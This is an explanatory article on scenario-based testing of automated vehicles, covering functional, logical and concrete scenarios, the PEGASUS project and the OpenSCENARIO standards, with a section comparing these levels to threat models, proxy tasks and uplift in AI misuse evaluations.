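# Functional, logical and concrete scenarios in automated-driving tests and in AI misuse evaluations

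## Scenario tests for automated driving and threat models for AI

Scenario-based testing checks whether an automated vehicle is safe. Engineers describe traffic situations in advance, then run the vehicle through them in simulation, on a proving ground or on the road. They write the descriptions at several levels of detail: a sentence that experts can discuss, a set of parameters with ranges, and a single case in which every value is fixed. AI developers have a similar problem when they want to know whether someone could use a model to build a weapon or break into a computer network. They must turn a description in words into tasks that a model or a volunteer can attempt. The vehicle engineers' levels are one possible way to organise that work.

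### Why engineers stopped relying on test miles

Manufacturers of driver assistance systems used to show safety by driving many test kilometres on closed grounds and public roads. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) judged that this is no longer affordable once the vehicle drives itself. The best-known calculation behind that judgement is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), where Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe.

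Their benchmark was the human driver. In 2013 American roads saw 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of n clean miles in a row is then Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that a vehicle is at least as reliable as R, testers need a clean run so long that a worse vehicle would have managed it with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C gives

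$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

for 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and they would have to do it without a single death.

That is a lower bound because it assumes the vehicle never fails. If the vehicle's fatality rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. A safer vehicle would take even longer to test because the events testers need to count would be rarer. More common harms can be tested in fewer miles. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could settle a claim about those, again assuming the vehicle never fails.

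The number of years is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on fleet size. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor accepted the figure of 8.8 billion miles but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in under six months. But a fleet of 100,000 cars is a product already on the road, and RAND asked what a developer could show before release.

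Retesting is a second difficulty that a larger fleet does not solve either. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, point out that, without further arguments, testers would have to drive the whole distance again for every new or slightly modified system. For a vehicle whose software changes often, the evidence would be out of date before it was complete. Neurohr and Möhlmann also compare the distance with the 4.3 million kilometres of paved road in the United States. A fleet driving 275 million miles would cover the equivalent of that network about a hundred times, mostly on stretches where nothing happens.

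Menzel and colleagues instead proposed choosing the situations and varying them on purpose, with a written record of where each one came from.

### Scene, scenario and operational design domain

The terms "scene" and "scenario" were defined before the three levels. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025), the field took both definitions from a 2015 paper by Ulbrich and colleagues, and the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 later adopted them with slightly different wording. A scene is a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, the moving objects, the state of every actor and observer, and the relationships among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) adds, also following Ulbrich, that a scenario has at least two scenes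 and includes the actors' actions and goals.

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to function, such as motorways in daylight and without snow. These conditions define a space of scenarios, which a developer can describe in words or in parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic literature review, calls the description in words the functional ODD and the one in parameters the logical ODD. The functional ODD covers a larger space than the logical ODD, and the review counts this mismatch as a major source of gaps in specifications. The problem occurs even in traffic, where almost everything of interest has a physical unit.

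### A car behind a truck, at three levels

Menzel and colleagues describe one situation at all three levels. They start with a functional scenario, which is written in natural language using a vocabulary that experts have agreed on. In their example, a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. The vocabulary includes terms for things ("car", "truck", "two-lane motorway") and for the relations between them ("follows"). Changing a term, such as replacing the curve with a straight road or two lanes with three, produces a new scenario. The vocabulary depends on the system. A motorway pilot needs words for weather and road geometry, while a system that parks cars in a garage needs words for the building's layout and may never need a word for rain.

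In the logical scenario, each term becomes one or more parameters, each with a range. The lanes become lane widths, the curve becomes a radius, and the two vehicles become positions along the lane. The verb "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's, because otherwise the ranges would include cases in which the car is in front. Engineers may also attach a probability distribution to a range, to record how often each value occurs on real roads, or specify a correlation between two parameters, such as lane width and curve radius. This example is simplified, and a real description of the truck would include its dimensions, weight and engine power.

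The concrete scenario then picks one value from each range and checks that the condition still holds. A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so one logical scenario can produce any number of concrete ones. Neurohr and Möhlmann print a similar example with its numbers, in which a vehicle approaches an obstacle on a two-lane road:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
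| Width of left lane | 3 to 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
| Width of right lane | 3 to 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
| Speed of tested vehicle | 100 to 150 km/h | 125 km/h |
| Position of tested vehicle | 80 to 100 m | 80 m |
| Position of obstacle | 80 to 100 m | 92 m |
| Condition | vehicle behind obstacle | holds (80 < 92) |

The functional-level sentence puts the vehicle below 100 km/h, but the range in the table begins at 100. This is probably a harmless slip in a teaching example, but it breaks the rule that makes the hierarchy useful. Each level should narrow the set of situations that the level above allows. The table's range covers situations that the sentence excludes, and a tester who saw only the table could not know this.

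### Why one level was not enough

The three levels are meant to resolve a practical conflict. Developers who follow ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, use scenarios at several stages of their work, and Menzel and colleagues found that the requirements for scenarios at these stages contradict each other.

In the first step, hazard analysis, experts rate each hazardous situation by how often the vehicle will meet it, how severe the harm could be, and whether the people involved could still control it. Because these experts come from different specialities and have to debate with one another, they need ordinary language and a shared vocabulary with one meaning per term.

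Engineers who write technical requirements need measurable quantities, so "keep a safe distance" has to become a number of metres. They need ranges of values, which also let them mark where safe values end and unsafe ones begin. A test in a simulator or on a proving ground needs a single value for everything that affects the vehicle, in a machine-readable format, so that a second run reproduces the first.

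No single notation suits all of these users, because people cannot read compact data formats and machines handle prose badly. Language models have made prose easier for machines to handle since 2018, but a model that reads the sentence about the truck must still get a curve radius from somewhere else. Engineers can also move through the levels in both directions. They can trace a failed run back to the use case behind it, and, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes for an adaptive cruise control system, they can extract a concrete scenario from a recorded drive and assign it to a logical one. The German research project PEGASUS worked with such recordings on a large scale. Later work added an abstract level, a formal statement of a scenario's constraints, between the functional and logical levels. The ASAM OpenSCENARIO standards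 now give several of these levels a machine-readable form.

In their 2018 paper, Menzel and colleagues point to established techniques for choosing values from the ranges, such as testing at the boundaries of a range or taking one representative from each class of similar values. They note that these techniques produce test cases systematically but provide no way of telling how much coverage is enough, a large question they leave open.

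### From a concrete scenario to a test case

A concrete scenario is not yet a test, because it does not determine the outcome. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) explains that the outcome stays hypothetical until the run because nobody has specified what the tested vehicle will do. The original definition of a concrete scenario is vague on this point. Neurohr and colleagues observe that it could mean only the starting conditions or the entire course of events, and they use separate names for the description before a run and the recorded trajectory after it.

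Menzel and colleagues turn a concrete scenario into a test case by adding the behaviour the tester expects and the equipment for running it. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case more briefly as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. ISO 26262 requires more documentation, including an identifier, a reference to the item under test, the environmental conditions, the input data over time, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations.

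Testers need to choose the pass criterion carefully. In the table above, the vehicle is 12 metres from the obstacle at 125 km/h and would cover that distance in about a third of a second. If the obstacle is stationary, no car could stop in time, so every vehicle would fail a "no collision" criterion. The tester would have to use another criterion, perhaps full braking within a set time, or drop the case as uninformative.

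### Threat models and misuse evaluations

In AI safety, the counterpart of the hazard description is the threat model, which describes who could cause which harm with an AI system, by what steps and with what resources. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) gives the example of AI that enables cybersecurity experts to build weapons previously available only to states. A narrower risk scenario adds details, such as one expert with a personal grudge who writes malware on the level of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the American standards institute NIST, describes public harm as often resulting from a chain of tasks, some of which a model helps with, while others require materials, infrastructure or a means of distribution.

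A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform, or help a person perform, one or more of those tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the main methods as automated tests, red-teaming by experts who probe the model for dangerous output, and trials with human participants. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for a step of the threat model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues warn that proxy results do not always predict real outcomes. They want evaluators to show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before applying its results to the dangerous task.

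Results also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The paper concludes that a success proves a model has an ability, but a failure may only show that the evaluators did not try hard enough.

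Uplift is how much better an actor does with the model than with the resources available without it. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where H is the performance of people with search engines and other ordinary tools, and HAI is the performance of people who also have the model. If novices completed 10% of a task without the model and 50% with it, U would be 5. If they could do none of the task without the model, U would be infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that the model has created a new kind of threat. They also recommend a set of runs with the AI alone, to see whether the human contributed anything.

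A threat model thus corresponds roughly to a functional scenario, and a proxy task with its scoring rule is much like a test case. It is less clear what belongs between them. The actor's skill, budget, tools and number of attempts could serve as parameters, as lane width and curve radius do, although few of them have natural units. Intent is harder to account for. The driver of the truck in the curve is not trying to make the car crash, and engineers can observe how often each radius and distance occurs on real roads. Someone who wants to misuse a model chooses values that suit the purpose and tries others if those fail. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that a misuse evaluation supports a claim of safety only where the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. The question is whether a refinement that works for traffic also works for deliberate misuse,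 where an opponent chooses the concrete case.

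## How the PEGASUS project built logical scenarios from traffic recordings

PEGASUS was a German research project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. Its seventeen partners included the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the testing organisation TÜV SÜD. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated the work. According to DLR's project page, *PEGASUS*, each manufacturer had its own test procedures, and the partners wanted a common way to assess every vehicle by the same criteria. A 2018 PEGASUS presentation put the budget at about 34.5 million euros, including 16.3 million in subsidies, and the labour at 149 person-years.

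The PEGASUS partners wanted to know how safe an automated vehicle must be and how to verify that it reaches that level consistently. In the talk *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, TÜV SÜD engineer Steininger (2019) gives the German counterpart of the RAND calculation. One fatal accident occurs on German motorways for every 614 million kilometres driven. To show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle halves that risk, testers would have to drive 6.14 billion kilometres. PEGASUS therefore looked for evidence in chosen scenarios.

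### The motorway pilot and its requirements

The test object was a "highway chauffeur", a Level 3 system on the driving-automation scale of the engineering association SAE. At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road but must take over when the system signals. The highway chauffeur drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency. The project partners left out construction sites, motorway entrances and exits, and extreme weather.

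*PEGASUS*, the final report from Bosch by Speh, Brade and colleagues, describes several assumptions that the partners had to remove from the first version of the requirements. One requirement had the vehicle detect a wet road from the driver switching on the windscreen wipers, but a driver who is not watching the road will not switch them on. Another had the vehicle estimate the road's grip while driving through a curve, when it would already be too late to slow down. The partners changed both requirements so that the vehicle receives the information in advance from roadside infrastructure. An uncorrected error at the functional level would have passed into every logical and concrete scenario derived from it.

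PEGASUS describes a traffic situation in six layers. The project's 2018 slides show five, and the sixth, for digital information, came later. The table shows the layers next to a logical scenario from the project's slides, in which the vehicle approaches a slow traffic jam on a curve in summer rain.

| Layer | What it contains | Ranges in the traffic-jam example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Geometry, number of lanes, markings | Lane width 2 to 4 m, curve radius 0.6 to 0.9 km |
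| 2. Infrastructure | Signs, barriers, traffic lights | Position of the speed-limit sign 0 to 200 m |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, cones, bollards | None |
| 4. Movable objects | Vehicles, people and their movements | Vehicle speed 80 to 130 km/h, jam speed 0 to 30 km/h |
| 5. Environment | Weather and its effects on other layers | Temperature 10 to 40 °C, rainfall 0.1 to 10 mm/h |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, radio messages | None |

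Layers let engineers change one part of a situation and keep the rest, but the parts are not independent. For example, rain (layer 5) reduces the grip of the road (layer 1) and can shorten the range of the sensors.

Someone seems to have chosen the ranges in the example at a desk. A lane 2 metres wide is narrower than a truck, and a jam that "moves slowly" may also stand still, so the numbers do not quite match the words, as in Neurohr and Möhlmann's obstacle example. A tester using these ranges would waste simulation time on roads that do not exist, or count a vehicle as safe because it handled them. The PEGASUS database was meant to take ranges from real traffic instead.

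### A catalogue built from possible collisions

To define classes for sorting traffic recordings, PEGASUS researchers started from a collision that would happen if the tested vehicle did not react. Many earlier projects had based their classes on experience, and these classes overlapped, so one situation could belong to two of them.

The researchers call the object in that collision the challenger because it forces the vehicle to leave its planned course. The challenger need not be at fault or even be a vehicle, since heavy cargo on the road can have the same effect as a braking car. The catalogue assumes that the tested vehicle is driving straight ahead at a constant speed. The researchers then asked which part of the vehicle the challenger would hit (front, rear or side) and which of eight positions around the vehicle it started from.

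Many of the possible combinations are the same case. In a front impact, for example, the challenger may start ahead in the vehicle's own path, as a slow truck does, or start ahead to one side and move across. From any other position it has to pass the vehicle first, so the researchers put all of those paths into one class. The eight starting positions therefore give three classes of front impact. The same reasoning produces the classes for rear and side impacts.

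Each class matches one or more crash types in accident statistics, so engineers can look up how often such crashes happen and how severe they are. A crash type alone would not be enough, because it describes how the situation ended but little of the movements that led there. The catalogue is designed to cover only collisions between two objects, so it leaves out a vehicle that loses its grip and slides off the road.

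Most real situations involve more than two vehicles. Describing each of them in full would multiply the combinations to test, so the catalogue describes only the challenger in detail and gives the other objects roles. An "action constraint" is an object that limits how the automated vehicle can respond, such as a car close behind that makes hard braking dangerous. A "dynamic occlusion" hides the challenger until late. A "causal chain" includes the object that made the challenger move, which matters because a good driver would anticipate the move. If a row of cars blocks the next lane except for one gap, engineers need to record only the gap's size and position.

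### Following a cut-in through the database

Speh and colleagues discuss a common motorway situation that shows how these roles fit together. A car in the right-hand lane is closing on a slow truck while a faster car approaches in the left-hand lane. The first car pulls out. For the faster car, this is a cut-in, with the first car as challenger and the truck as the cause.

*Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues, describes the processing chain for such a recording. The speeds and distances below are invented for illustration. Suppose a test car with sensors was driving at 120 km/h when the other car pulled out 20 metres ahead at 100 km/h.

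1. The owner of the data converts the recording into the common format, with the same signal names, data structure and coordinates as every other recording.
2. The database indexes the file, checks the format and assigns access rights, since competing companies share the system.
3. Common algorithms calculate signals that the sensors did not measure. One is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Here the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, and the time to collision is 3.6 seconds.
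4. Other algorithms calculate, for each moment, how likely it is that the recording shows each type of scenario. The likelihood of "cut-in" rises as the other car crosses the lane marking.
5. The system cuts out the few seconds in which that likelihood is high and calculates performance indicators that summarise them.
6. It assigns the clip to the logical scenario "cut-in" and adds its values to the distributions for that scenario. The 20-metre gap becomes one entry among the gaps from all recorded cut-ins, and the speed difference becomes another entry in its own distribution.
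7. A selection metric picks parameter combinations for testing and stores them as test specifications, together with ratings for exposure, severity and how well a human driver could control the situation.

A range exists only after the sixth step, and it comes from many clips, because a single clip shows just one point in the logical scenario. Pütz and colleagues designed the chain to accept very different inputs, including field tests, studies of everyday driving, accident databases, driving simulators and expert knowledge. A simulated drive records everything, while an accident report may cover only the last moments before the crash and describe the surrounding traffic roughly.

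The clip needs one more conversion before it can serve as a test. The sensors on the recording car measure distances relative to that car, and its human driver probably braked when the other car pulled out, so the recorded gap already includes the driver's reaction. Pütz and colleagues convert the relative distances into absolute paths for the surrounding traffic, so that the tested system can change the outcome by braking earlier or later than the driver did. The drawback is that the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does, whereas a real driver who saw the faster car slow down might have pulled out sooner.

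### How far the recordings reach

A distribution of gaps describes the roads and times at which the gaps were recorded. If most recordings come from daytime drives on three-lane motorways, the range may be wrong for a two-lane motorway at night, and recording more hours on the same roads will not correct it. Speh and colleagues list overestimated representativeness as one reason a passed test may not support the claim engineers want to draw from it.

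Even perfectly representative recordings can miss rare events. Suppose the database holds 1,000 independent cut-ins and none has a gap below 5 metres. If such gaps made up a share p of all cut-ins, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is still about 5% when p is 0.3%, so the data cannot rule out that three cut-ins in every thousand are that close. Ending the range at the smallest recorded gap leaves out the cases in which a collision is most likely. Engineers can extend the range by judgement, but the recordings don't support the added part.

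Any information that the common format has no field for is lost. Whether the car behind the truck indicated before pulling out matters a great deal for deciding who was at fault. If the format did not record indicators, analysts could not use the database to tell cut-ins with a signal from those without one.

The frequencies also change once the automated vehicle is on the road. Speh and colleagues expect a motorway pilot to keep a larger distance from the car in front than people do, which invites more drivers to cut in. They split the probability of an accident into three factors:

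$$P(\text{accident})=P(\text{potentially critical})\times P(\text{critical}\mid\text{potentially critical})\times P(\text{accident}\mid\text{critical})$$

A cut-in test helps to estimate the last factor, the chance of an accident once the situation is critical. The first factor depends on how the vehicle drives when nothing is wrong, and the middle factor depends on how well it anticipates trouble. Human drivers anticipate trouble almost by instinct, and nobody knows how many dangerous situations they defuse this way. Recordings of human drivers therefore give an unreliable estimate of how often an automated vehicle will need the abilities shown in the test. Drivers also adapt to the system, as people who misuse an AI model do, although few drivers are trying to cause an accident.

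### Scenarios from data and scenarios from experts

In PEGASUS, people derived the scenario classes from geometry and took the values from recordings. An algorithm could instead find both the classes and the ranges of values by grouping similar stretches of driving, without a catalogue. This may reveal patterns that the people who write catalogues would miss. But the algorithm finds only what the recordings contain, and it is hard to prove that every relevant type of scenario has its own group.

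Recordings of human driving cannot show accidents caused by failures that only automated vehicles have, such as a sensor reporting an object where there is none, so experts have to identify these risks by analysing the system. Speh and colleagues separate such automation risks from accidents and near misses, dividing the sources of scenarios by what a test result would show. Accident databases contain situations in which people failed, so a vehicle that passes has done better than they did, and one that fails has done no worse. People handled the situations in near-miss recordings, so a failure there counts against the vehicle.

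Criticality filters make this problem worse. They select the recordings that came close to an accident, which saves work because most driving is uneventful. But an automation risk can start in traffic that looks harmless and becomes critical only because the vehicle reacts wrongly. A filter applied beforehand would discard that situation. Speh and colleagues therefore conclude that criticality must not be used to select scenarios that test for automation risks. For other scenarios, they note that a filter can miss a dangerous situation, which then goes untested, or mark a harmless one as dangerous, which gives the vehicle credit for handling a danger that didn't exist.

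I would not read this as an argument for experts over data.

Expert analysis can also fail, because an engineer who suspects a risk still has to write a scenario that triggers it. If the scenario doesn't, a system can pass the test and still have the fault. Speh and colleagues suggest checking whether the scenario exposes the fault in a system known to have it.

### From simulation to the road

A logical scenario still contains far too many cases to run. The traffic-jam example has ten parameters in its full form, and trying five values of each would give 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. According to Steininger's slides, PEGASUS divides the work among three platforms.

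Simulation covers all the logical scenarios. A program varies the parameters, searches for safety violations and then looks for the borders of the regions where they occur. On the proving ground, testers run selected scenarios with the complete vehicle, including critical cases from the simulation and tests that regulations require. In one cut-in test, the object that moves into the vehicle's lane is a soft target, so a failure does little damage. Drives on public roads have no direct link to the logical scenarios. The testers choose the route, weather and time of day and look for surprises, which they add to the database and replay in simulation.

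Each selected test case has to represent many others that nobody runs. Speh and colleagues treat varying a case's parameters as a way to check that assumption. If a vehicle passes a cut-in with a gap of 20 metres but fails with a gap of 19, either the vehicle is not robust or the engineers have grouped cases that should be separate.

The simulator also needs checking. The project poster *Verification*, by Groh, Wagner and colleagues, proposes validating it scenario by scenario, because testers cannot run every case on the road or validate a simulation as a whole. Testers record a real drive, rebuild it in simulation with the same driving software, and compare the two. Where the results agree, they may add simulated variations of that scenario to the test programme.

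When Groh and colleagues rebuilt a scene from precise reference measurements, the driving software performed better in simulation than it had on the road, because the simulation gave it ideal information. Rebuilding the scene from the vehicle's own sensor data did not fully remove this advantage, because a consistent scenario description smooths out some of the sensor errors. A pass in simulation is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the road, even in the same scenario.

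### Judging a run and stating that the vehicle is safe

PEGASUS assesses a run in four stages: whether the vehicle kept a safe distance, whether it avoided a collision, whether its own behaviour caused the critical situation, and whether it did what it could to mitigate the harm. Steininger shows a run that fails the first two stages, passes the last two, and passes overall.

This is defensible, since some collisions are unavoidable for any vehicle, such as the one with the stationary obstacle 12 metres ahead. But it makes the result depend heavily on the judgement of causality, which was the least developed part. Speh and colleagues return to the car behind the truck to show why causality is hard to judge. Early on, either driver could prevent the conflict by slowing down or speeding up, and it is hard to say who ought to. Once the car behind the truck has indicated in good time, the faster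 car must slow down. If the car behind the truck pulls out suddenly without indicating, the faster car can only brake. Fault becomes easier to assign as the drivers have fewer options, but engineers still need a number for "in good time", which Speh and colleagues thought they might derive from court judgments.

The partners decided they did not have enough time left to develop a causality metric and recommended that later projects do so. In a second example in the Bosch report, the table lists a car that followed too closely and a car that cut in as at fault, and a car that braked hard as not at fault. The text, however, says that the car that cut in would pass the test. This is probably a slip for "the car that braked", but in a real assessment it would have reversed the result.

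The last step combines the test results into part of the safety argument. For release, Steininger requires that developers follow the relevant safety standards and that the vehicle be expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers. He takes the second requirement from the German government's ethics commission. He says that the test concept ensures, by way of example, that systems perform at least as well as humans, but also that valid statistical proof is impossible before launch. These statements are consistent only if the first refers to the tested scenarios and leaves open how the vehicle compares with human drivers over all its driving. PEGASUS therefore expects manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after launch and keep improving them.

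Speh and colleagues report that the PEGASUS partners gave up looking for a single safety figure. The partners could not guarantee that the set of scenarios was complete or determine how likely each concrete scenario was, so they could not convert test results into accidents per kilometre. A common score would also have compared systems unfairly. If it covered only the scenarios a system is designed for, a system with few functions could match a more capable one by attempting less. If it covered all motorway scenarios, a system that handled many of them badly could beat one that handled a few well. The partners preferred to compare performance with a reference level for each scenario, although this requires knowing how well people do in each one.

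### From motorways to cities

The catalogue depends on motorway conditions, where the tested vehicle travels straight ahead and the surrounding traffic moves in the same direction. At an urban intersection, vehicles turn and cross, pedestrians step out between parked cars, and a traffic light may change who has to give way. The successor project VVM (Verification and Validation Methods) addressed urban traffic for Levels 4 and 5, where the system no longer relies on a driver to take over. Its researchers focused more on finding out what makes a situation dangerous before setting the parameter ranges. For a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, they would ask how the blocked view leads to a collision, then choose parameters that affect this, such as the van's position and the pedestrian's speed. Engineers can still use recordings to estimate the values, but they need the explanation of the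 danger to decide which values to record.

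## How standards define the levels and the step between them

The PEGASUS partners could write scenarios in any format they agreed on, but a company that passes a scenario to a supplier or a test laboratory needs a published format, usually OpenSCENARIO. According to Neurohr and colleagues, the firm VIRES promoted an early version within PEGASUS and another research project, ENABLE-S3. The format later passed to ASAM, an association in which carmakers, suppliers and simulation companies write standards together.

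ASAM now publishes two standards under the name OpenSCENARIO. OpenSCENARIO XML is a file format in which the author lists what each vehicle does and when. OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is a programming language in which the author states conditions and software finds a course of events that meets them.

### Instructions in XML, conditions in DSL

An XML scenario is a storyboard, which ASAM (2026) divides into stories and acts. An act begins when a condition is met, such as a vehicle exceeding a certain speed. Within the act, events determine when actions happen. In the example of the car behind the truck, the event could be the gap shrinking to 30 metres, and the action a lane change to the left.

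The format was first meant for concrete scenarios. Version 1.1 extended it to logical ones, and ASAM (2022) explains how version 1.2 handles them. Every parameter in the scenario file must have a default value, so the file alone always describes a concrete scenario. The scenario's author can add a second file with parameter distributions that override the defaults, and the two files together form a logical scenario. According to Neurohr and colleagues, a carmaker used this method to write logical scenarios, derived from UN Regulation No. 157, for an automated lane-keeping system.

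DSL, by contrast, is declarative and constraint-based, according to ASAM's *Introduction* (2024). The author describes what should happen, not how to make it happen. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) puts a typical scenario at 20 to 50 lines in DSL and 150 to 300 in XML, although far more simulation tools can read XML. The PEGASUS database was built to supply probability distributions, but version 2.1.0 of DSL has no built-in function for them, so an author who knows how often each gap occurs on real roads has to add that information through external code.

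The two standards began as versions 1.x and 2.x of a single standard. In 2022 ASAM planned to merge them by the end of 2024, but it split them instead to prevent confusion, according to its *Backward compatibility*. ASAM (2026) now encourages the two project groups to keep their concepts aligned but does not require it.

ASAM released the first DSL version, 2.0, in mid-2022. Its project page gives the date as 20 June and its datasheet as 20 July. Gamage and Gamage date the release to July 2020, but the development project was only starting that year. Version 2.1.0 followed on 7 March 2024. Gamage and Gamage describe version 2.2.0 as a release candidate under public review, but ASAM released the final version on 19 March 2026. The current XML version, 1.4.0, dates from 19 May 2026.

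### Refinement as a subset

Menzel and colleagues described the step from one level to the next in words. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter of the DSL standard, defines it with sets. Every scenario allows certain situations, which ASAM calls its legal space. Writing L(A) for the legal space of scenario A,

$$A \text{ is a concretization of } B \quad\text{if}\quad L(A)\subseteq L(B)$$

ASAM also calls concretization "refinement". In one of its examples, a scenario in which a police car cuts in refines one in which an emergency vehicle cuts in, because every police car is an emergency vehicle. The obstacle example from the first section is not a refinement, because no speed fits both its sentence and its table.

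The definition also determines what a test result means at the level above. If a vehicle fails in a situation that A allows, the failure counts at both levels, because B allows that situation too. Passing in the situations A allows does not show that the vehicle would pass in all those B allows, because B may allow many that A leaves out. Even a large number of passed concrete scenarios is not enough unless the tester can show that they represent the rest.

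A scenario that no real vehicle could carry out corresponds to the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so under this definition it is a refinement of any scenario. Engineers therefore also need to check that the refined scenario is possible.

### The abstract level and the code for each level

Because subsets can shrink by any amount, ASAM treats abstraction as a continuous spectrum and names ranges within it. Scenarios at the abstract level, which ASAM places between functional and logical, express their intent as constraints that both people and machines can read. Neurohr and colleagues trace the idea to logics that researchers had developed since 2011 to prove that motorway manoeuvres are safe. Interest grew when engineers turned to city traffic, where relations between road users matter more than single values. A 2021 paper led by Neurohr first defined the abstract level, and ASAM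 adopted it for DSL.

The following listings describe a car that pulls away and accelerates. The logical and concrete versions are shortened from ASAM's examples, and the abstract version is an illustration in the same syntax.

Abstract:

```
scenario pull_away:
    my_road: road with:
        keep(it.min_lanes >= 2)
    car1: vehicle
    v1: speed
    v2: speed
    keep(v2 > v1)
    do serial:
        car1.drive() with:
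            along(my_road)
            speed(v1, at: start)
            speed(v2, at: end)
```

Logical:

```
car1.drive(duration: 24s) with:
    lane([2..4])
    position(distance: [25m..60m], at: start)
    speed([0kph..20kph], at: start)
    position(distance: [150m..350m], at: end)
    speed([40kph..80kph], at: end)
```

Concrete:

```
car1.drive(duration: 24s) with:
    lane(3)
    position(distance: 50m, at: start)
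    speed(0kph, at: start)
    position(distance: 250m, at: end)
    speed(60kph, at: end)
```

The word `keep` introduces a constraint. The abstract version's only constraints are that the road has at least two lanes and that the car is faster at the end than at the start. It doesn't specify a map, duration or speed. The logical version gives ranges, and every final speed in those ranges is higher than every initial speed, so the speed constraint is always met. Each value in the concrete version lies inside the matching range.

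### Two kinds of concrete scenario

The concrete listing fixes the car's speed and position at the start and the end, but not in between. ASAM calls this an attribute-level concrete scenario, in which the author has specified every attribute but software still works out the path. In a trajectory-level concrete scenario, the position and state of every actor are known for every moment.

In an example from Neurohr and colleagues, an actor starts at the point (−50, 100) with a velocity of (10, −5), and the scenario lasts 20 time units. Where the actor ends up depends on the model of its behaviour. With a model that keeps the velocity constant, the actor reaches (150, 0), but with one that brakes, it would end up somewhere else. The starting values are the attribute-level scenario, and each model turns them into a different trajectory.

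A scenario has to leave the tested vehicle's path unspecified, because the test is meant to show how that vehicle reacts. Leaving the surrounding traffic's trajectories unspecified is a weakness, since another simulator may fill them in differently. ASAM acknowledges that neither standard guarantees the same results in different tools, and that the more abstract a scenario is, the less likely a second user is to reproduce the same cases. A laboratory that wants to repeat a failure therefore needs the recorded trajectories as well as the scenario file.

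### Ranges that contain impossible cases

ASAM warns that a logical scenario may include combinations that break the laws of motion. The logical listing above is its own example of this. At constant acceleration, a car covers the average of its initial and final speeds multiplied by the time:

$$d=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\,t$$

With t = 24 seconds, the speeds in the ranges give these distances:

| Speed at start | Speed at end | Distance in 24 s |
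|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 40 km/h | 133 m |
| 0 km/h | 60 km/h | 200 m |
| 20 km/h | 40 km/h | 200 m |
| 0 km/h | 80 km/h | 267 m |
| 20 km/h | 80 km/h | 333 m |

The position ranges allow any distance between 90 metres (from 60 to 150) and 325 metres (from 25 to 350). A program that draws each value separately could require a car to cover 325 metres while going from 0 to 40 km/h, when it would cover only 133 metres at constant acceleration. In the last row, the car needs 333 metres, which is more than the ranges permit. In the concrete scenario, the car goes from 0 to 60 km/h over 200 metres, which is exactly the distance it would cover at constant acceleration.

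The two speeds and the starting position determine the final position. If a tester tried five values for each of these four quantities, at most 125 of the 625 combinations could be consistent. The tester can avoid inconsistent combinations by drawing values for three of the quantities and calculating the fourth.

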